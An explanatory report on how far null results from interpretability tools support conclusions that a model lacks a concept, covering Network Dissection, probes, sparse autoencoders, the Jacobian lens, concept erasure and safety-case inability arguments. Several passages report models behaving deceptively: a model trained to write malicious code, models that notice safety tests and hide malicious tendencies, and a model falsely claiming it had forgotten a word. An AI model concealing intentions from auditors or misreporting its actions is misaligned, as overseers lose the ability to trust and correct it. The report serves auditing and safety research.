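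Researchers can reduce a floor effect by choosing easier tasks, allowing more time or recording partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. They estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that people with models got further. The results for the 21 steps aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. The internet group did better only on the last step of molecular cloning, producing two DNA assemblies without errors, which was required to complete the core sequence.

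## If a network's units match no label on a list, is the concept missing?

Question sets and trials judge a model by what it, or the people using it, get right. Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead. One common method compares the network's units (single artificial neurons, or filters in an image network) with a label set. It can fail to find a match in two ways, which people often confuse:

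- A unit without a label: nothing on the list describes what makes the unit active.
- A label without a unit: no unit is active mainly on examples of a listed concept.

When no unit matches a label, we can conclude that the network lacks the concept only if the network would have represented it with a dedicated unit and the comparison would have found that unit. A unit that matches no label may still track a concept, unless the list covers everything the unit could track, including combinations of concepts.

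### How Network Dissection declares a match

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a standard procedure for image networks. The procedure uses Broden, a collection of images with 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record how active a unit is at each location.
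2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, and mark the areas above it.
3. Compare the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that carries a given label, across all images with labels of that category.
4. Declare a match if the overlap, called intersection over union, is above 0.04:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

If several labels pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score.

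The scoring scale is misleading because the marked area is so small. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach only 30%. But if a concept covers 5% of the image area, a unit whose marked area lay entirely on that concept would score only 0.005/0.05, or 0.10. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the marked area has to lie on the concept, compared with 5% by chance.

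The same arithmetic shows that some concepts can't match any unit. If the marked area is 0.5% of the images, no unit can match a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them or less than 0.02%. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9%, and a perfect detector for it would score at most 0.055. For a colour that covered more than 12.5%, Network Dissection would report a null result whatever the network had learned.

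Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes how many units match but doesn't change how networks rank. This supports using the method to compare networks, but a non-match doesn't show that the concept is missing, since a different threshold could produce a match.

### Units without a label

Bau and colleagues caution that a unit will score badly if it matches a human concept that Broden lacks. In their evaluation, people looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network, and could describe 57 of the 96 units in its first layer. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for only 37% of those 57 units, but accepted 82% of the descriptions that people had written. In the last of the five layers examined, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels. Bau and colleagues blame the poor result in the first layer on Broden's limited range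 of colours and textures.

A poor list can also produce a wrong match. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that was labeled "crosswalk", although people saw horizontal lines.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the same network and labelled images but let labels combine with "and", "or" and "not". One unit in a scene classifier matched "(water or river) and not blue". Allowing up to ten labels per formula raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099.

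A combination of labels can match a unit that no single label matches. Suppose a unit is active only on white buildings, and that white covers 20% of the images, buildings 15%, and white buildings 2%. The unit scores 0.025 for "white" and 0.033 for "building", so neither matches, but it scores 0.25 for "white and building".

The longer the list of possible descriptions, the more likely one is to fit a unit by chance. Broden's 1,197 labels give about 2.9 million combinations of two labels joined by "and", "or" or "and not". A researcher who searches them all should check the best-fitting combination on images not used in the search.

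Free-text descriptions don't require a fixed list. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and OpenAI scored the predictions against the neuron's real activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. The other neurons may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that GPT-4 failed to spot or put into words. A null result with free text therefore depends on the explainer's skill rather than the length of a list.

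### Labels without a unit

Freiesleben points out that in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any unit. That leaves roughly 900 labels without a matching unit. Some of them were unlikely to match because Broden has only 38 images for the average scene label and as few as ten for some labels.

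But an experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that even a well-illustrated concept can be in a network without matching any unit. They took a layer of 256 units in AlexNet and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and produce exactly the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

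The rotated layer therefore failed to match at least 80% of the concepts that had matched before, although it still contained all the information about them. If a comparison misses at least 80% of the concepts that are present, a non-match has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.8, which is very little evidence of absence. Real networks aren't randomly rotated, so the ratio for an ordinary layer could be lower. To estimate it, researchers would need to take a set of concepts they know the network uses, as a positive control, and count how many match a unit.

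A unit that matches a label may not be where the network stores the concept. Up to 37 of ResNet's units matched "airplane". Freiesleben cites a follow-up study in which removing the units associated with a class reduced performance on that class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He says a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes how the network handles the concept. Network Dissection checks only the first condition. Freiesleben uses these results to argue that networks don't store human concepts in single units. If he's right, we should expect most concepts that a network has learned to have no matching unit.

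### What a failed probe rules out

A probe avoids the rotation problem because it reads all of a layer's units at once. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and rotating the layer only changes which weights it needs. But a probe can still miss a concept that is present.

The best-known case is a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. With only the linear results,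 the researchers might have concluded that the model kept no proper record of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then went back to linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same model and type of probe and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. The error rate fell below 1% in the later layers.

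To see why this matters so much, write $m = 1$ if a piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it doesn't. Write $t = 1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The piece is black when $m \times t = 1$:

| Whose turn | Whose piece | $m$ | $t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | theirs | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | black |

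A linear probe computes a score $\alpha m + \beta t + c$. The scores in the two black rows add up to $2c$, and so do the scores in the two white rows, so no choice of weights can put both black rows above a cut-off and both white rows below it. If the model stores $m$ and $t$ but not their product, a linear probe can't read the colour. On Black's turns, though, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those positions could read the colour easily.

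Both teams also edited the activations to change a square's state, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This meets Freiesleben's second condition and shows that the model was using the record that the linear probes for black and white had failed to detect.

### Stronger probes and control tasks

If a probe fails to find a concept, a more powerful one may succeed only because it computes the concept itself, and a powerful enough probe can do this for almost any concept. In Othello, for example, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a probe that could play through the game would recover the board even from a network that had only copied its input.

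*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the limits on the reader part of the definition of information. For a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information that activations $X$ carry about a label $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any classifier in the family can achieve, first without the activations and then with them. If the table's four rows are equally common, $m$ and $t$ carry 0 bits about colour for a linear classifier and 1 bit for a classifier that can multiply them. They carry 1 bit about "mine" for either classifier.

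A failed probe shows that one family of classifiers can't predict one set of labels well from the network's activations, but only if training found something close to the best classifier in that family. With too few training examples, a probe can fail even though another classifier in the family would succeed.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe succeeds because the model represents a property or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which a probe can predict only by memorising it. A linear probe got about 97% of parts of speech right and 71% of the arbitrary labels. A more powerful probe did no better on parts of speech but got about 93% of the arbitrary labels, which makes its success on parts of speech less informative about the model.

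If a probe fails to learn a concept but scores high on a control task, where it has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels from the same activations, its failure is less likely to be due to a lack of power or training data. Researchers claiming that a concept is absent should therefore report the strongest probe that failed. To claim that it is present, they should report the weakest probe that succeeded.

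### Concepts that aren't on any human list

Probes and Network Dissection need examples that people have labelled. Freiesleben makes this point about concept activation vectors, a method that finds a direction in a layer's activations separating images with a concept from images without it. The method can't find a non-human concept, since nobody could supply the examples.

Researchers can also look for concepts without starting from a list of labels. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. To screen out familiar ideas, they kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. They also required that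 another network could learn each concept from example positions.

The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts. All four solved more of them after studying AlphaZero's answers to similar puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there were only four players and each was compared only with their own earlier score, so practice could also have helped. But it suggests that some of the concepts were real enough to teach, even though a list of standard chess terms would have had no labels for them.

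### A library of 33,732 labels

Broden's list is short by current standards. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Atlas, a library of 33,732 labels for text. They built most of it in four steps:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters.
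3. Madsen and colleagues discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't fit together well.
4. A language model named the remaining clusters, and repeated rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.

A concept can drop out at any of these steps. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the tags miss a concept, no later step can recover it. The share of concepts that fall under science, 38%, reflects the texts the team sampled. Only eight labels concern AI alignment, and those came from a fixed list that the team drew up separately.

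Madsen and colleagues checked the labels with a language model and human annotators. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model gave at least 2 to 98% of 12.2 million pairs of a concept and a passage, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. Nine annotators tried to name each of 100 concepts from its most typical words. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

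All of these checks start from labels already in the library, so they show that most labels mean something but not that the library is complete. To test coverage, someone could ask people to name the concepts in new passages and count how many of those concepts are in Atlas.

Missing labels on individual passages cause another problem. Nobody checked which concepts a passage doesn't contain, so when Madsen and colleagues trained a program to apply the labels, they treated a missing label as unknown, not as a "no". But the formula they give for training their language model, Steerling-8B, counts a missing label as a "no". Steerling could therefore learn not to detect a concept in passages where the labelling program had missed it.

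Madsen and colleagues use Atlas to build a model, Steerling, with a place for each label, so nobody has to search the finished model for a matching unit. But they didn't rely on the list being complete. They added three times as many unnamed concepts, about 101,000, for the model to define during training, and a residual channel for whatever the named and unnamed concepts leave out. The residual accounts for about 12% of the total size of the contributions to the model's output scores, and removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

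When Madsen and colleagues tried to steer an early version of Steerling by adding a named concept's direction to its activations, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much of the direction they added. They attribute this to the model's training, which had not included such interventions. A concept's failure to activate was therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't learned it.

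### Reading a model through its own vocabulary

Another approach uses the model's own vocabulary as the list of labels. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. To build it, the researchers measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The average for each layer $\ell$ is a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

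The lens can reveal things that the model doesn't write. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, it showed "halfway" and "done". In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". An auditor might hope to run this in reverse and conclude that a model has no such intention if no such word appears. There are several reasons not to:

- The basic lens has an entry only for concepts that fit in a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases.
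- In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise.
- Most of the model's internal features lie outside what the lens picks out. With that part suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, though it struggled with complex reasoning.
- The lens averages over contexts. If a direction made "black" more likely on Black's turns and less likely on White's, as "mine" might in the Othello model, the two effects could cancel out.

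The thousand prompts also affect the result. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese, then used both to read the same activations. On Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, the two lenses gave different top words for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top words for only 1% to 10%.

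The two lenses often found related things. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese name for London. At that layer, the two lenses gave different top words for 51% of prompts, but for 75% of all prompts the same feature contributed most to each lens's top word. He et al. found these features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's output vocabulary. A search for "London" among the Chinese lens's top words would have found nothing. Searching further down the ranking, and for translations and synonyms, would catch some of these cases.

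A match can also be ambiguous. All senses of "bug" share one score, so a match to that label doesn't show whether the model is representing an insect or a software fault.

These limits matter most when an auditor wants to know whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during some safety tests, and when they removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it otherwise concealed. If those words don't appear, the model may not have detected the test, or it may represent it in a form the lens doesn't capture. He and colleagues propose refitting the lens on texts that mention oversight more or less often, to see whether conclusions about test awareness change, but haven't yet done so.

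## If a learned feature dictionary has no entry for a concept, does the model lack it?

Comparing labels with single units can miss a concept that a network spreads over many units, and a fixed list of labels can omit it. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid both problems. It is a small network that learns its own list of directions, or features, from a model's activations, and researchers name the features afterwards. The list, or dictionary, can have millions of entries, so a missing entry looks like better evidence that the model lacks a concept than a missing match on a list of 1,197 labels.

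A concept's absence from the dictionary can be weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

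The autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activity:

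$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. Neither term refers to concepts. A concept that rarely appears in the training text, or that barely changes the activations, may get no feature because adding one would hardly reduce the average loss.

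Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries don't capture anything in the remaining variance or anything represented only in other layers.

To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can also test the name by changing the feature's activity. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

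### How an entry can go missing

When a search finds no entry for a concept that the model has, there are three likely reasons:

- The autoencoder never learned it. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries had a group of features about earthquakes, for example, with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest dictionary.
- The autoencoder learned it in another form. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.
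- The autoencoder learned it, but the feature's name doesn't mention it.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe two other ways a concept can change form. Concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature. A general feature can also stop responding to certain cases because more specialised features cover them.

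Feature names can mislead because they usually come from the strongest examples. Nearly all the texts that most activate the bridge feature mention the bridge. But a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active, according to the researchers' own ratings. Its author estimates from a graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. A commenter adds that a concept such as deception could be represented in the weak activations of features named after something else. Templeton and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper by noting that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That makes the names more useful for steering the model, but someone searching them for "deception" could still miss a feature that weakly represents it.

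### The London boroughs test

Templeton and colleagues searched for boroughs and other concepts in three steps:

1. They gave the model a prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to.
3. A human rater decided whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

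The rater needed a fairly strict rule, under which an explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

Templeton and colleagues take the missing boroughs as a sign that the model has many more features than they found, which larger dictionaries might extract. But the search could have missed features for some of these boroughs. The rater could have rejected a feature because its explanation was vague, or the right feature could have ranked just below the ones checked. The most active features also don't always have the largest effect. In a separate analysis of two prompts, a feature's activity correlated only 0.12 with the effect of switching it off, compared with 0.81 for a measure based on the model's gradients.

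A dictionary may also capture a borough through a combination of other features, without a separate entry for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

The 60% figure helps in interpreting a missing entry, whatever the reason for the other 40%. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding a concept the model knows and almost no chance of finding one it doesn't. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so an auditor who began with even odds that the model knew the concept should still put the probability at about 29%.

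### Why rare concepts are missing

The 60% doesn't apply to every concept, because common concepts are much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100–200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated how often each name occurs by searching a stand-in for the autoencoder's training text, although the search overcounted some names, such as "lead". Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and elements that appeared rarely did not.

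The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was similar across the four categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That rule implies roughly these thresholds:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
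| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but it reaches concepts only about 12 times as rare, because most of its features are dead. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need about a billion live features. If 65% of features were dead, as in their largest dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. They think finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take far more computing than training the model did.

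This matters for hazardous knowledge, since the details that would help a weapon-maker are often rare in ordinary text. The 34-million-feature dictionary has features for broad topics such as discussions of biological weapons and modifying viruses to spread more easily. But a particular laboratory technique could be far below the frequency threshold, and its feature would then probably be missing whether or not the model knew the technique. A missing feature for a concept well above the threshold would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept. If 95% of the concepts the model knows at that frequency have features, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05.

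Even if the dictionary had a feature for a technique, that wouldn't show that the model could carry out the technique. Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Dictionaries trained for rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were trained on text very similar to the model's training text, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determined the threshold. If the dictionary's training text matters, auditors can look for rare concepts by training a dictionary on different text instead of adding billions of features.

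In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) adapted a feature dictionary to physics. They started with an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Using a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers, they searched a large collection of web text for similar passages and trained the dictionary further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they trained another copy of the dictionary further on the whole collection.

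To see which terms each dictionary covered, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most encourages the model to produce. The specialised dictionary's lists included a clearly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. The model was the same in both cases, so the autoencoder's training text must account for at least some of the missing features. (A token on a list is only a rough sign that the dictionary has a feature for the concept.)

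Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to give more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst. Where ordinary training minimises the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, their version minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but with $t=5$ this formula gives 2.86, close to the higher loss. They report that it covers more rare concepts, but that its features give less precise control over the model.

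Finding nothing in a specialised dictionary is better evidence that the model lacks a concept than finding nothing in a general dictionary of the same size, provided that the retrieved passages cover the concept. But an auditor needs a sample of relevant text to start from, so the method helps little with a concept that nobody suspects. For hazardous subjects, someone also has to collect and handle the dangerous text.

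### Variation between training runs

Whether a dictionary has a feature can also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, only about 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

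*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that suitable designs and training can make learned features more consistent. It reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for real language models, using TopK autoencoders, which keep only the most active features for each input. The score is the average similarity between matched features, not the percentage of features that recur. The paper also reports that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is, which is a concern when searching for rare concepts.

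An auditor can train several dictionaries and search them all. If each training run independently had a 30% chance of learning a feature for a concept, five runs would have an 83% chance of learning it at least once. But the runs aren't independent for a concept that is too rare, because every run would probably miss it.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared dictionaries of different sizes. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed from its 1-million-feature dictionary, only 7 had a counterpart among those listed from the 34-million-feature one. It concluded that autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that Anthropic's lists weren't exhaustive, and was 80% confident that searching the whole larger dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing 15. The objection seems right. Counting a feature as absent because it isn't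 on a published list is the same mistake as treating a failed search as proof that the model lacks a concept.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries on images whose contents people had already labelled, including a set of bird photographs with annotations for 312 attributes, such as the pattern on the breast. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. To compare the images $A$ that activate a feature with the images $L$ that have a label, they used the F1 score:

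$$F_1 = \frac{2|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. For each label, they looked for the best single feature, then for a small group, usually up to three features. They counted the group as active if any member was. This helps when a concept has split across several features. Suppose eleven features each cover a separate eleventh of a concept and never respond to anything else. The best single feature scores 0.17, and three together score 0.43. Even the second score looks like a poor match, although the dictionary covers the whole concept.

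Joining features with "or" doesn't help when only their overlap specifies the concept, as with New York City.

Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues ran the same matching procedure on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its score. That score rose with dictionary size, so without the correction a large dictionary would seem to contain more of the labelled concepts than it does.

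After the correction, every type of dictionary tested on CLIP's bird data still scored well below linear probes trained on the same model outputs. The outputs therefore contained information about the attributes that the dictionaries' features didn't isolate, even in groups of three. For such attributes, a poor match with the dictionary's features would wrongly suggest that the model lacks the concept.

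Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. In TopK dictionaries for the bird images, the features in larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. Enlarging a dictionary to miss fewer concepts can therefore produce more wrong matches. These dictionaries were tiny compared with Anthropic's, so the best sizes may not carry over to language models.

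### Finding unknown concepts or testing for known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that dictionaries do well in studies that look for unknown concepts and badly in studies that act on known ones. If researchers know which concept they want and have labelled examples, they can train a probe for it directly. An autoencoder is trained without those labels, and whether it learns a feature for the concept depends on what helps it reconstruct activations. The bird results fit this argument.

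The best argument for using a feature dictionary instead of probes is that probes need labelled examples, which are often scarce or wrong. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the one or two examples they had used to find each feature, then compared probe and feature in seven cases where changing the feature had steered the model successfully. The probe's direction worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five, which included secrecy and errors in code. But choosing cases where the feature worked favoured the features, and they accept that probes may do as well or better with more examples.

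They also point to the Othello model, where linear probes failed until researchers chose the right labels. An autoencoder doesn't need labels chosen in advance. In another case, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. One of the active features represented internal conflict, which they hadn't thought to look for. Increasing that feature's activity made the model say that it couldn't forget the word.

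This reply supports using dictionaries to suggest what to test for. It is much less useful to an auditor who has searched for a known concept and found nothing, because that auditor has already chosen the label. A well-validated probe would usually be a better test, and features found in the dictionary could help choose the probe's labels.

### Erased concepts in image models

Developers of image generators sometimes try to remove a concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. They usually check whether this worked by prompting for the concept and looking at the images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test whether a concept that no longer appeared could be brought back without changing the prompts or the model's weights.

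They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, and confirmed that the original model drew the cat and the edited one didn't. They trained autoencoders on the original model's activations and applied them to both models. Most of their tests concern features whose response to the concept had weakened after the erasure, rather than features that had persisted. They took a few dozen of these weakened features, added their responses from the original model back into the edited model as it drew new scenes, and used a detector to check the images for the concept. As a control, they applied the same values to an equal number of randomly chosen features.

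They planned to test 13 concepts with six erasure methods, which makes 78 pairs, and 67 of these passed the initial checks. Counting the pairs in which the concept returned in at least half of the images gives:

| Type of concept | Pairs tested | Concept returned in at least half of images | Highest rate with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 20 | 44% |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 | 14% |
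| Copyrighted content | 20 | 3 | 5% |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 6% |

The 44% came from a single pair, and random features otherwise rarely recovered anything. So the choice of features matters, and general disturbance doesn't explain most of the recovery. The figures are somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and this table uses whichever gave the stronger test result for each pair. The detector also accepted some images that showed only a texture or a part of the object.

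The recoveries show that the edited model could still use the concept's direction to draw it, even though many auditors would take the weakened feature as a sign that the concept was gone. This doesn't show that the model had kept the concept. Shi and colleagues note that the dictionary and the added values both carry information from the original model, so the intervention may have supplied what was missing. A similar model that had never learned to draw cats would make a good negative control. If the same intervention produced cats there too, recovery would be weak evidence of what the erasure had left behind.

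Monet's style never came back under any of the six methods, but the detector recognised it in only 47% of the original model's images, so the test would have missed many successes. Pikachu is a better test, because the detector recognised it in every original image and in at most 25% after the intervention. Even so, Shi and colleagues say that a null result applies only to the direction and strength they tested.

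### Measuring how often the search would succeed

To learn anything from a missing entry, an auditor needs positive controls, which here are comparable concepts that the model is known to have. The boroughs are one example, with a detection rate of about 60%. Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello model. At that 5% rate, a missing feature has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95, so it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the concept. Because the rates differ so much, an auditor can't rely on a rate measured on another dictionary.

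For a hazardous technique, the auditor could count how often it appears in the training text, choose harmless technical concepts that are equally rare and specific, and question the model to find out which of them it knows. The auditor would then run the same search for each known concept, with the same prompts and rule for judging names, and for invented techniques to measure false matches. If the search found all of 30 known concepts and none of the invented ones, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 10%. A missing entry for the hazardous technique would then be at most about a tenth as likely if the model knew the technique as if it didn't.

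An auditor who wants to use an existing feature to monitor the model also needs to measure how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring this, partly because it's hard to generate suitable test texts without bias. As a basic check, they showed that the bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

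The model must also have learned the comparison concepts in a similar way to the hazardous one. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text like the model's original training data, without the conversations Anthropic used to turn it into an assistant. The detection rate for boroughs or chemical elements, which the model learned from ordinary text, may therefore greatly overstate the rate for a concept it learned only from those conversations.

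## How do developers and regulators turn null results into decisions?

An auditor who finds no sign of a dangerous ability in a model's answers or activations can at best estimate how likely that result would be if the model had the ability. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. One way to decide is with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

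In a safety case, developers usually use null results to support an inability argument, which is the argument that a system is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* reported that developers largely relied on such arguments, sometimes without stating them explicitly.

### From a threat to "cannot cause the harm"

The template works through an example about hacking:

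1. The developer names a threat, such as an AI system that lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks that are safe to test. Here they are hacking puzzles in which the player has to find a string hidden in a practice system.
3. Evaluators run the model on the puzzles, and it falls short of an apprentice's score.
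4. The developer concludes that the model can't give a non-expert that much help. If the same holds for every other threat, the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk.

Each step needs an assumption. The last row below comes from *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out the inability argument for dangerous capabilities in general.

| Step | What the developer has to assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
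| From the harm to a list of threats | The list includes every threat that matters | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| From a threat to a proxy task | A model that fails the proxy would fail the real task | Commercial pressure leads evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on |
| From the proxy task to a failed test | The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | An attacker has better training examples |
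| From the failed test to safe use | The model will stay incapable while people use it | Users build better software around it, or it learns from them |

More trials can tighten the upper bound on the model's success rate at the puzzles, but they don't support any of these assumptions.

Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* has the developer promise to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when a new threat appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the case depends on how well the developer reacts rather than on null results from tests. The template acknowledges that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

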